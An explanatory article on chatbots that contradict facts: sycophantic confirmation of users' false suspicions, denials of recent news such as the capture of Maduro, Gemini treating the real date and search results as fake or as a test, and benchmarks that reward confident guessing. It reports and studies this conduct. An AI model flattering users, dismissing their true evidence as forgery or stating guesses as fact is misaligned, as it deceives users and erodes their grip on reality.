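# Chatbots that contradict facts, and users who believe them over their own judgement

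## What it means for a chatbot to replace a person's view of reality

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that generate a reply one small piece at a time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. People use chatbots to write, program, talk over their private lives and find out what is true. A growing number say they go to a chatbot instead of a search engine, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from a journalism research centre at Columbia University.

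Some chatbot answers are false. Often this has little effect, because the user spots the error or never relies on the answer. But sometimes a user trusts a chatbot's false account of the facts over their own perception or memory, or over outside evidence. "Reality substitution" is a convenient description of this, but it is not a settled technical term, and researchers who study parts of the phenomenon use various other names.

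### Two conditions and two routes

A chatbot replaces a person's view of reality only when its account is false and the person trusts it over evidence they already have or could easily get. A user who reads a false answer and dismisses it keeps their own view. A user who gives up a mistaken memory because a chatbot corrected it does trust the chatbot over themselves, but this doesn't count as replacement because the correction is true and leaves them better informed.

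A chatbot can replace a person's view of reality by denying what she saw. Suppose a woman stands across the street from the town library one evening and watches it burn. The next day she asks a chatbot where to return her books now that the library is gone. The chatbot replies that there was no fire, that the library is open as usual, and that she may be thinking of a fire in another town. Because it was dark and the answer is so definite, she begins to wonder which building she saw.

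A chatbot can also replace a person's view of reality by confirming a mistaken suspicion. Suppose a man suspects a colleague of reading his email because she asked about a holiday he had mentioned to nobody. The holiday is on the office's shared calendar. He describes the exchange to a chatbot and asks whether he is being paranoid. The chatbot replies that his instinct is correct and that her question is a classic sign of snooping, so he stops looking for a more ordinary explanation.

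When the chatbot agrees with the man, it displaces his doubt and the evidence he could easily have checked by opening his calendar or asking a colleague. If he had been certain beforehand, and would have stayed certain whatever the reply, the chatbot would have changed nothing and the case would fall outside the definition. This makes confirmation much harder to establish from the outside than denial. The woman's belief visibly changes direction, but the man only becomes surer of what he already suspected, and nobody can tell from a transcript what he would have concluded alone.

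Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Their scale, "reality distortion potential", measures how far a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs. Letting a wrong statistic pass counts as mild, while confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information counts as severe. The models rated 0.076% of conversations as severe. Because these ratings don't show whether the user believed anything false, the team also looked for signs of belief, such as a user acting on a false premise, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this figure a lower bound, since someone who acts on a bad answer may never come back to report it.

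In conversations rated moderate or severe, the chatbot most often flattered users by agreeing with something they already believed. Outright invention was rarer. This suggests that Claude, at least, distorts a user's view of reality more often by confirming beliefs than by making things up. The comparison is uneven, though, because the scale has no separate level for denying a true event.

The two routes need separate treatment because a remedy for one can worsen the other. A chatbot that gave way whenever a user objected would serve the woman at the library well but the man with the email badly. Giving way can also produce absurd answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, the user calls this completely false, and the model apologises and says the capital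 is Edinburgh.

### Neighbouring ideas

Most of the existing terms describe chatbots that agree too much. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) discusses "epistemic drift", Morrin and colleagues' name for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality, and "delusion reinforcement loops", in which repeated affirmation hardens a false belief. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) adds "reality testing drift". "AI psychosis", the term newspapers favour, suggests an illness, and the woman at the library is not ill. Fewer terms describe denial by a chatbot. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), a scheme for cataloguing threats to privacy, uses "gaslighting" for a workplace chatbot that tells an employee his holiday is approved and later denies having said so. That usage comes close, but it covers only a chatbot's denials of its own earlier words.

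The familiar term "hallucination" refers to a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". A statement can be a hallucination even if nobody believes it. In an earlier version of that work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the same team asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles with three different years, all wrong, but Kalai knew the correct answer and would not have believed them. Reality substitution happens when the person asking does believe the false answer, either because they are less able to judge it or because they defer to the chatbot even though they could judge it themselves.

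Researchers also sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a common division between factuality errors, which conflict with checkable knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from a text or instruction the user supplied. The library reply is a factuality error. A faithfulness error can do the same harm if a user trusts a wrong summary over the document itself.

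Deception differs because it requires someone who intends to mislead, and the woman could have been misinformed without anyone intending it. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations as statistical errors that would arise even if a model learned from text with no mistakes in it. An operator could also instruct a chatbot to deny the fire, and a user who believed the denial would be just as wrong. The definition covers both cases because it depends on what happens to the user's beliefs, whatever the motive.

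Ordinary persuasion can lead to true or false beliefs, but the listener reaches them by weighing reasons. In reality substitution, the user believes something because the chatbot said it. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, since chatbots give arguments for their claims and an invented statistic looks like a real one. A useful test is whether the user would still hold the belief after learning that the chatbot had no basis for it. If not, the user was relying on the chatbot's word.

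That leaves deference, which means adopting another's answer because they gave it. People are usually right to do this, as when they rely on a pharmacist for a dose or a calculator for long division. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a theory on which a source has "epistemic authority" for a person if a rational judge would expect it to get closer to the truth on some matter than that person would alone. Sharma and colleagues state that deference is harmful only if it leads to distorted beliefs. Trusting a source that is wrong feels the same as trusting one that is right, so only an outsider, or the user later on, can recognize reality substitution. The term doesn't imply that the user was foolish, since a person can have good reasons to defer to a source that turns out to be wrong.

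### How a chatbot produces an answer

Both invented replies came out of the same machinery, and it has several parts that can fail separately.

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, in which the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts well what comes next in passages from a very large collection of text. The model can then continue almost any text plausibly. As a by-product, it can also state many facts without looking them up, which is called its stored knowledge. The collection contains errors and half-truths, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and the model learns from those too.

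The training data also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it contains little or nothing. This date can be well in the past. According to CJR, the version of ChatGPT that reporters tested in January 2026 had a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months earlier. A model with that cutoff has no stored record of a library fire last Tuesday, but it has plenty of text in which the library is open.

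Post-training then gives the model its manner of answering. Sharma and colleagues describe a common method in which people give feedback on the model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict what people prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers now also use other methods, including artificial examples that they generate from written rules, but human feedback remains central. People like to hear that they are right, so a known side effect of this feedback can be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The reply to the man with the email looks sycophantic.

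Before a user starts a conversation, the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) has usually given the model instructions, called a system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these instructions supply up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviour. Users rarely get to read them. Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that in April 2026 Anthropic was the only major laboratory that published the system prompts for its consumer chatbot. Even Anthropic leaves out the versions it uses when web search is on.

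One published example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has an instruction for each route. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026, after Claude Opus 5's training data ended, so the prompt tells the model about the suspension and adds that, if someone asks, Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". It also instructs the model not to reinforce the beliefs of a user who shows signs of losing touch with reality, and allows it to "validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs". The instruction about beliefs is general, but the one about denial covers a single episode that somebody at the company had to think of and write down, and no operator will do that for the library.

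Web search is the more general fix for a model's outdated knowledge. The system retrieves documents and gives them to the model when it answers. But a chatbot that can search does not always do so. CJR explains that searching costs money and takes time, so automated routing decides whether to search for each question, using rules that the companies do not disclose and probably keep changing. Claude users can also turn search off. In January 2026, ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and CJR attributes the denial to ChatGPT not running a search.

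Two more terms, calibration and abstention, describe better answers. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. It abstains when it declines to answer or says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It would have been enough for the chatbot to tell the woman at the library that it had no information about this week.

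### From one false statement to the next

A single wrong answer changes a user's picture of the world when the chatbot states it confidently, the user accepts it, nothing outside the conversation corrects it, and the user then builds further beliefs on it. The process stops if any of these steps doesn't happen, so each is worth examining separately.

A chatbot's tone matters separately from whether its claims are false, because a hedged error gives the user a reason to look further. Tone is also a poor guide to reliability. Drawing on earlier work, Alnasser and colleagues observe that models can sound authoritative even when their confidence is poorly calibrated, and that users often treat them as authorities anyway.

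Accepting a chatbot's claim is hard to separate from failing to check it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* suggests that human-like language itself seems to encourage people to rely on a chatbot's text when they could verify the facts. In a conversation, the most natural check is to object and see how the chatbot responds. Alnasser and colleagues tested this by sending scripted objections such as "That's completely false" to 14 models and analysing 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, yet they apologised to, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85%. Even when they explicitly apologised, they kept the claim in 59% of replies. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim outright least often, in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so most often, in 40%.

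The models in that experiment had no search tools, and the study did not test whether each model was right to stand firm. But if the same objections move one model fifty times as often as another, then whether the woman wins her argument depends largely on the model and is weak evidence about the library. To find out, she needs to walk back down the street or phone somebody. A confident denial can make her less likely to check. CJR warns that such answers risk persuading users that they have been manipulated, which gives them a reason to distrust the sources that would have corrected them.

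Once the man holds the first belief, he can base others on it. If the colleague reads his email, then the meeting she moved last month looks different, and so does the promotion he missed. He can bring each of these to the chatbot. In most of the conversation groups that Sharma and colleagues examined, the potential for distortion grew as the exchange went on. The chatbot contributes to this as well as the user, because it generates each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies. *Engagement-Optimized Care* reports statistical modelling of chat logs from people who had delusional episodes. In that modelling, the chatbots' influence on their own later output kept distorted material going after the user's original contribution. People can also act on such beliefs. Micky Small, whose story appears in OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026),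 waited on a beach for a soulmate whom ChatGPT had invented.

A chatbot's false claims could also change what a user remembers. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) contains a thought experiment about a man, LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot for much of his remembering. The chatbot invents a place, and he may come to have a rich, sensory memory of having been there. If something like this can happen outside a thought experiment, a user who later checks the chatbot against their own memory will find that the two agree.

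## Why chatbots deny events that have happened

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, because most people use those. It also tried Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces much of their responses.

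ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and the user had probably mixed up real events with misleading accounts of them. The likely causes it gave were sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and confusing sanctions or criminal charges with military action. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It said any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not get the question wrong, though he quotes neither answer.

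Accounts differ on how long the denials lasted. In Spain, Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reported that ChatGPT denied the raid for most of the day, and that users on AI forums complained of chatbots dismissing their screenshots of the news as fakes or rumours. But Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired's test and found the problem gone, and several Slashdot readers got up-to-date answers from it that afternoon. These reports are compatible if ChatGPT gave different people different answers on the same day, which would be a clue to the cause.

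### From an old fact to a false denial

A chatbot's stored knowledge ends at its cutoff date, which for ChatGPT was September 2024, when Maduro was still president. An automated system decides whether to search the web. If it searches, the model receives that morning's reports and can answer correctly.

In the third step, a model that doesn't search has only its training to go on, so it reports the old state of the world as the current one. This is a small error in itself. "Maduro was president when my training data ended" would have been true, but ChatGPT's answer left out "when my training data ended".

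In the fourth step, the model has to explain why the user's question contradicts its stored knowledge. If the reply keeps the stored facts, the easiest explanation is that the user is misinformed. Training data includes many articles debunking false reports of coups, arrests and deaths, which may be why ChatGPT's explanation sounded ready-made, although nobody has traced where it came from. Another possible cause, which the newspaper Levante-EMV mentions without giving a source, is rules that developers have written to limit hoaxes by making chatbots doubt sensitive political claims.

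The fourth step, calling the news misinformation, probably does the most harm because it gives users a reason not to check the news. Users told only that Maduro was president at last report would know to check it.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", given the models' cutoffs. It also quoted Marcus, who says language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past". The Tow Center, the research group behind the CJR article, disagreed. It argued that if the cutoff were the real limit, the answers would always be out of date. On 5 January, two days after the raid, its researchers asked ChatGPT Wired's question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. The Tow Center blamed the wrong answers on inconsistent decisions about when to search.

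The retest is weaker evidence than it looks because it was a single query, and in those two days news coverage had multiplied and OpenAI could have changed its routing rules. Marcus believed the company had patched the problem within hours, but he had observed only that the answer changed. The reports from 3 January support the Tow Center better. Accurate news was already online when Wired asked, two rival chatbots answered correctly, and ChatGPT gave some users the right answer later that day. OpenAI may have stepped in or the routing may have varied, but in either case ChatGPT's use of search changed while its cutoff stayed the same.

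Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, explained its failure to Wired by saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this means that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have relied on outdated data. CJR says the reply was technically accurate because it mentioned late 2025, which is generous, since the reply gave no date when it stated that there had been no invasion.

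Wired and the Tow Center mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about what users are entitled to expect. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Perplexity advertises content from the web in real time. The Tow Center therefore calls a failure to search on a plain current-events question a product defect. It adds that reminding people that chatbots may be stuck in the past makes them responsible for routing decisions they can't see. The Tow Center's position seems right for a service that sells itself on real-time answers.

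Besides better routing, the users needed chatbots to admit when they didn't know something. One Slashdot commenter observed that nobody would have complained if the chatbots had said they knew nothing about recent events. Models often guess instead, partly because developers' tests tend to reward guessing.

### The decision to search

The companies don't disclose their routing rules, so outsiders have to infer them from the models' behaviour. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were general knowledge, and half were about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The researchers believed those dates were after every model's cutoff. Each question included "not enough information" as an answer, and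 each model could use its own company's search tool.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast did well, searching on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, did not use its search tool on 152 of 191 news questions. In 90 of those cases it chose "not enough information" instead of searching, and in the other 62 it answered anyway. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

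The wording of a question also mattered. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year, "recent" or "today". To measure the effect, Pathirage and Srijomkwan used a score that runs from −1 to 1:

score = (questions where the model acted on its ignorance − questions where it ignored it) ÷ all news questions

A model counted as acting on its ignorance if it searched and then answered correctly. It counted as ignoring its ignorance if it didn't search, unless it gave the right answer for the right reason. That exception counted as neither, as did a search that ended in a wrong answer or none. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one. Some of that drop may come from searches that failed, since the score requires a correct answer as well as a search, but the researchers conclude that the cues themselves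 help to trigger searching.

Wired's question about Maduro had no date in it and no word like "today". "Why did the United States invade Panama and capture Manuel Noriega?" has the same form, and a model can answer it from stored knowledge because those events happened in 1989 and 1990. A system that relies on wording to separate questions about the news from questions about history could easily treat the Maduro question as history.

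The study has problems, most of them noted in the paper. It ran each question once and never checked its method of detecting searches against the companies' raw output. The method didn't work at all for Gemini. Because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini also never received a sentence telling the other models to search only for current information or obscure facts. These problems make a close ranking of the products unreliable. That sentence probably doesn't explain Mistral Small's result, because Grok 4 Fast received it too and searched anyway.

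Without a search tool, all five models chose "not enough information" on between 43% and 77% of the news questions, and on at most 0.5% of the general ones. So models can often tell the two kinds of question apart, at least when the question offers that answer as an option, which questions typed into a chat window don't.

Searching every time would avoid missed searches, but it costs money, takes time and can make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that search when no search could help, for example because nobody knows the answer. Irrelevant or noisy results can make a model less likely to decline to answer. Searching also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) found that four OpenAI and Anthropic models with search correctly answered only 61% to 71% of questions about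 recent changes.

### Rejecting evidence that is already there

Chatbots have reportedly called screenshots fake when shown them as evidence of an event. Missed searches cannot explain these denials, because the model already had the evidence.

The best-known example is from November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had early access to Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, BusinessGhana reports, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account, in which the model kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and listed the "dead giveaways". It also cited tiny details in image thumbnails as proof that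 they were AI-generated.

Then Karpathy realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini wrote, "My internal clock was wrong," and apologised for gaslighting him. BusinessGhana notes that the search confirmed headlines Karpathy had already supplied, including one about the delay of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI.

The headlines were the same, but this time they came from the model's own search instead of from the user. That suggests the source mattered a lot, although the search also returned more material, and a single conversation can't separate the two effects. Some distrust of users' documents is sensible, because anyone can fake a screenshot, and a chatbot that accepted every one could easily be led to confirm false beliefs. But in Karpathy's conversation, the model treated every new piece of evidence he offered as a likely forgery. He also thought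 he might have been given an early version with an outdated system prompt, in which case the operator's own instructions could have led the model to the wrong year.

Search did not always fix the problem. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) published extracts from the reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro displays before it answers. In February 2026 he asked it who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the 2026 news items in its search results as signs of "alternate reality or satire". When he asked about the leading language models, its reasoning described real ones, such as GPT-5.2, as speculative.

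The oddest extract came from a question about the vice president hosting a talk show. The model's reasoning described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and included the guess that somebody was testing the model. The instructions gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the reasoning cited it as further evidence of a test. Telling the model the date is a natural first step for an operator who wants to prevent this kind of mistake, but here it made no difference or made things worse.

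Kaufman adds that Gemini "nearly always" arrived at a reasonable answer. Date disbelief, the tendency to treat the true date or recent documents as fictional, mistaken or a test, can run throughout a model's reasoning without reaching the user. Displayed reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what determines an answer. The extracts therefore show that the tendency persisted after a successful search, but not that it often misled anyone.

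In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, an undated post on a Google forum, a user describes asking Gemini to convert a website in Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Gemini offered to add links supporting some claims about a war, but it made up the links and they didn't work. It then explained that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several current, working links.

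### Stored knowledge against supplied documents

Researchers have studied this kind of contradiction, which they call a context-memory conflict, for years, mostly with simpler material than Karpathy's. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) defines it in two steps. A model first answers a question without any document, and this answer counts as its stored knowledge. The model then gets the same question again, preceded by a document that contradicts its first answer. The new answer either repeats the stored one, follows the document, or does neither.

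How often models keep a memorised answer when the text they are given contradicts it varies widely between experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in a passage with other names, and models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written counter-evidence, and models followed it 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages at once, and models relied on memorised answers in fewer than 3.6% of cases. Models seem more likely to follow evidence when it is better written and more plentiful.

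That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that Karpathy's articles should also have persuaded the model. They may have failed because they concerned something that changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) tested how readily a supplied text moves a model off its stored answer, comparing stable facts with facts that change over time or that people dispute. Changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a text would fail to persuade the model, ahead of how well known the fact was. This is unfortunate, because people most need to supply documents for facts that change, such as who governs Venezuela or what year it is.

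Models sometimes abandon correct answers when they are given text that contradicts them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who tested GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time of the Maduro raid and belongs to the same generation as the model that dismissed true reports from Caracas. On tasks that called for stored knowledge, its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the researchers added plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

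There also doesn't seem to be a single switch inside a model that developers could set to make it rely on the document. Some earlier work had suggested one in the model's attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Certain heads appeared to draw mainly on either memory or context. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports a finding by Li and colleagues (2025) that these heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changes slightly. Adjusting a head may therefore not reliably push a model towards either one.

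In ordinary use, documents help chatbots a great deal. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models on documents that change over time. Without the documents, GPT-5 had the best average score, 35.39%. A Claude model scored 25.91%, partly because it often declined to answer, but with the documents its score rose to 64.39%. Given a correct document, models could also reject false premises they otherwise accepted, which matters for the confirmation route. Refusing outright to believe good evidence looks like an exception, and it needs a more specific explanation than a general preference for memory.

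Models now also grade other models' answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines what happens when the answer key contradicts what the grader learned in training. A grader with an old training cutoff could mark an up-to-date answer as wrong, and if a developer used those grades in training, other models could learn the same error.

### How Gemini came to doubt the date

The most direct evidence on the origin of date disbelief comes from a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models. In an earlier update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. The team did not claim that this holds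 for other companies' models.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* then looked for the source of particular traits. To measure date disbelief, the team wrote 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. A second model flagged any response that expressed doubt, in the reasoning or the answer, that the year was 2026. The score was the percentage of responses flagged. It counts private doubts like those Kaufman found as well as open denials, and it doesn't measure the quality of the summaries.

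Gemini 3 Flash doubted the date after its normal fine-tuning, but Olmo 3, an openly released model, did not. The team fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and varying which model had written the answers. The resulting model doubted the date when trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers. Answers by two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave much the same result as Olmo's.

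The model seems to have picked up the trait largely by imitating Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Because the trait changed when the same prompts were paired with different answers, it was not fixed by pretraining or caused by the selection of prompts. The experiment explains how the trait passes from one Gemini model to another, but not how the first one acquired it.

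Next the team looked for the answers that mattered most. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. The team tried treating these cases differently from the other 9,266:

| Answers in the 734 date cases | Answers in the other cases | Does the trained model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (cases removed) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as much as before |

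About 7% of the answers were enough to produce date disbelief, and replacing them was enough to prevent it, yet removing them barely helped. Removal leaves the model with no examples of how to handle dates, while it still learns to imitate more than 9,000 other answers by Gemini. The team says the behaviour then "leaks in". Replacing the removed answers with Olmo's prevents this because they show the model what to do with a date instead.

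The team isn't sure how the leak works. The model may learn from all the remaining answers what sort of assistant would write them, and that sort of assistant may also doubt dates. A more mundane possibility is that milder examples got through the filter and the model generalised from those. Google DeepMind also tried the swap on 2,327 cases in which an answer mentioned that it might be taking place in a simulation. These affected date disbelief no more than their number would predict, although they might have seemed the likely source because Kaufman's extracts mention simulations and tests so often.

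These are informal, preliminary results on one family of models, and some readers doubted that the trait is peculiar to that family. A commenter on a copy of Google DeepMind's post described a quick comparison of two of Google's open Gemma models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The Gemma models doubted the date, but "not much more than Qwen". The commenter asked the team to publish its prompts so that others could check. The test settles little, because it was quick and didn't include Gemini. But ChatGPT has also reportedly dismissed real screenshots, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Google's models, even if it is severe in Gemini.

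One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether this behavior was a side effect of training Gemini to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a document to take control of a model. Such attacks often involve strange claims about the model's situation, so a model trained to resist them might also reject strange news. This is a guess, and the DeepMind experiments did not test it. Another reader proposed training models on a description of their own situation, including the fact that search results will one day surprise them as much as they would surprise a person who had spent months in a cave. The DeepMind results give this approach some support, since training on good examples worked and deleting bad ones did not.

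### Whether current models still do it

The problem is older than any of these systems. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a user asked it where to see the new Avatar film. Bing insisted that it was 2022 and the film had not come out yet, and scolded him when he objected.

Evidence of these denials from 2026, three years later, includes the Maduro denials, Kaufman's extracts and the DeepMind tests. In Howling Infinite's undated post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a blogger describes persuading ChatGPT to accept the rise of the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi but not the fall of Maduro, so a model can accept one recent event and still deny another. Anthropic evidently still considered denial a risk too, given its instruction to Claude Opus 5 about the suspended models.

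Published tests lag behind the products. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's paper appeared in October 2026 but tested a version of GPT-5 mini from August 2025. It is unclear whether the models released in autumn 2026 still deny recent events. Flat denials of major news have probably become rarer where chatbots search readily, as GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did. But those two still failed to search on nearly one news question in ten, and many people use models inside programming tools and other products where search may be off or absent. Without search, a model has only its outdated training data to compare with what the user says.

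## Why chatbots state guesses as facts

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

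When ChatGPT denied the raid on Caracas, it was repeating something that had once been true, but here the models had no earlier fact to repeat. Kalai's team, three of whose four members worked at OpenAI, explained in 2025 that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that the way developers then test their models rewards guessing. This only partly explains the assured tone, and people's ratings of chatbot answers probably account for much of the rest.

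### How a model learns the form of an answer without the fact

The words "her birthday is" nearly always come before a date. A model that never learned the date has still learned that a date belongs there, so it can write a well-formed sentence without knowing the birthday. Training text seldom includes admissions of ignorance, because people who don't know a stranger's birthday don't usually write about it. But adding more such admissions would not solve the problem, according to Kalai and colleagues.

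Their proof connects two tasks, generating true statements and recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. The proof treats the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| as the number of valid ones, the result is:

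rate of false statements generated ≥ 2 × (share of quiz answers that are wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 arises because the false statements share half of the quiz equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model wrongly accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates the statement at least twice as often as the quiz contains it. The model can also wrongly reject true statements. Pretraining tends to make it generate improbable-looking statements about as often as they occur in real text, and if it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, most of those it generates will be false.

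The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small because a consistent over- or underestimate would make the model's predictions worse.

Applied to birthdays, the formula counts 364 false dates for each person and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model gets 10% of the quiz wrong and δ is zero, at least 0.2 − 0.005, or about 19%, of its replies about birthdays must be false. To avoid all false statements, a pretrained model would have to depart from its training text, for example by saying "I don't know" much more often than people write it.

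A model's score on the quiz depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to have seen each one. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species she saw only once. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species she hasn't recorded. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

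Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear constantly in the training text. A date in an obituary or a decision in the notes of a town meeting may appear once or never. Facts about the library in the earlier example are closer to this second group.

Models have often made up references even though authors and publishers mention books and articles in many places, so rarity doesn't explain every invention. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be a cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also found that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" on ten separate attempts. Models process text in chunks that can contain several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. A DeepSeek model that first spelled the word out got the right answer.

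### Why tests reward guessing

The proof covers pretrained models, and developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

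"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions could give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points and a fair answer containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so a habit that raises scores tends to survive even though benchmarks don't usually train a model directly. OpenAI's figures for two small models from 2025 show how much the scoring rule matters. Both were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below give each model's score under two rules, calculated from the percentages that Kalai and colleagues report.

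| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score if errors cost 0 | Average score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −2.01 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.56 |

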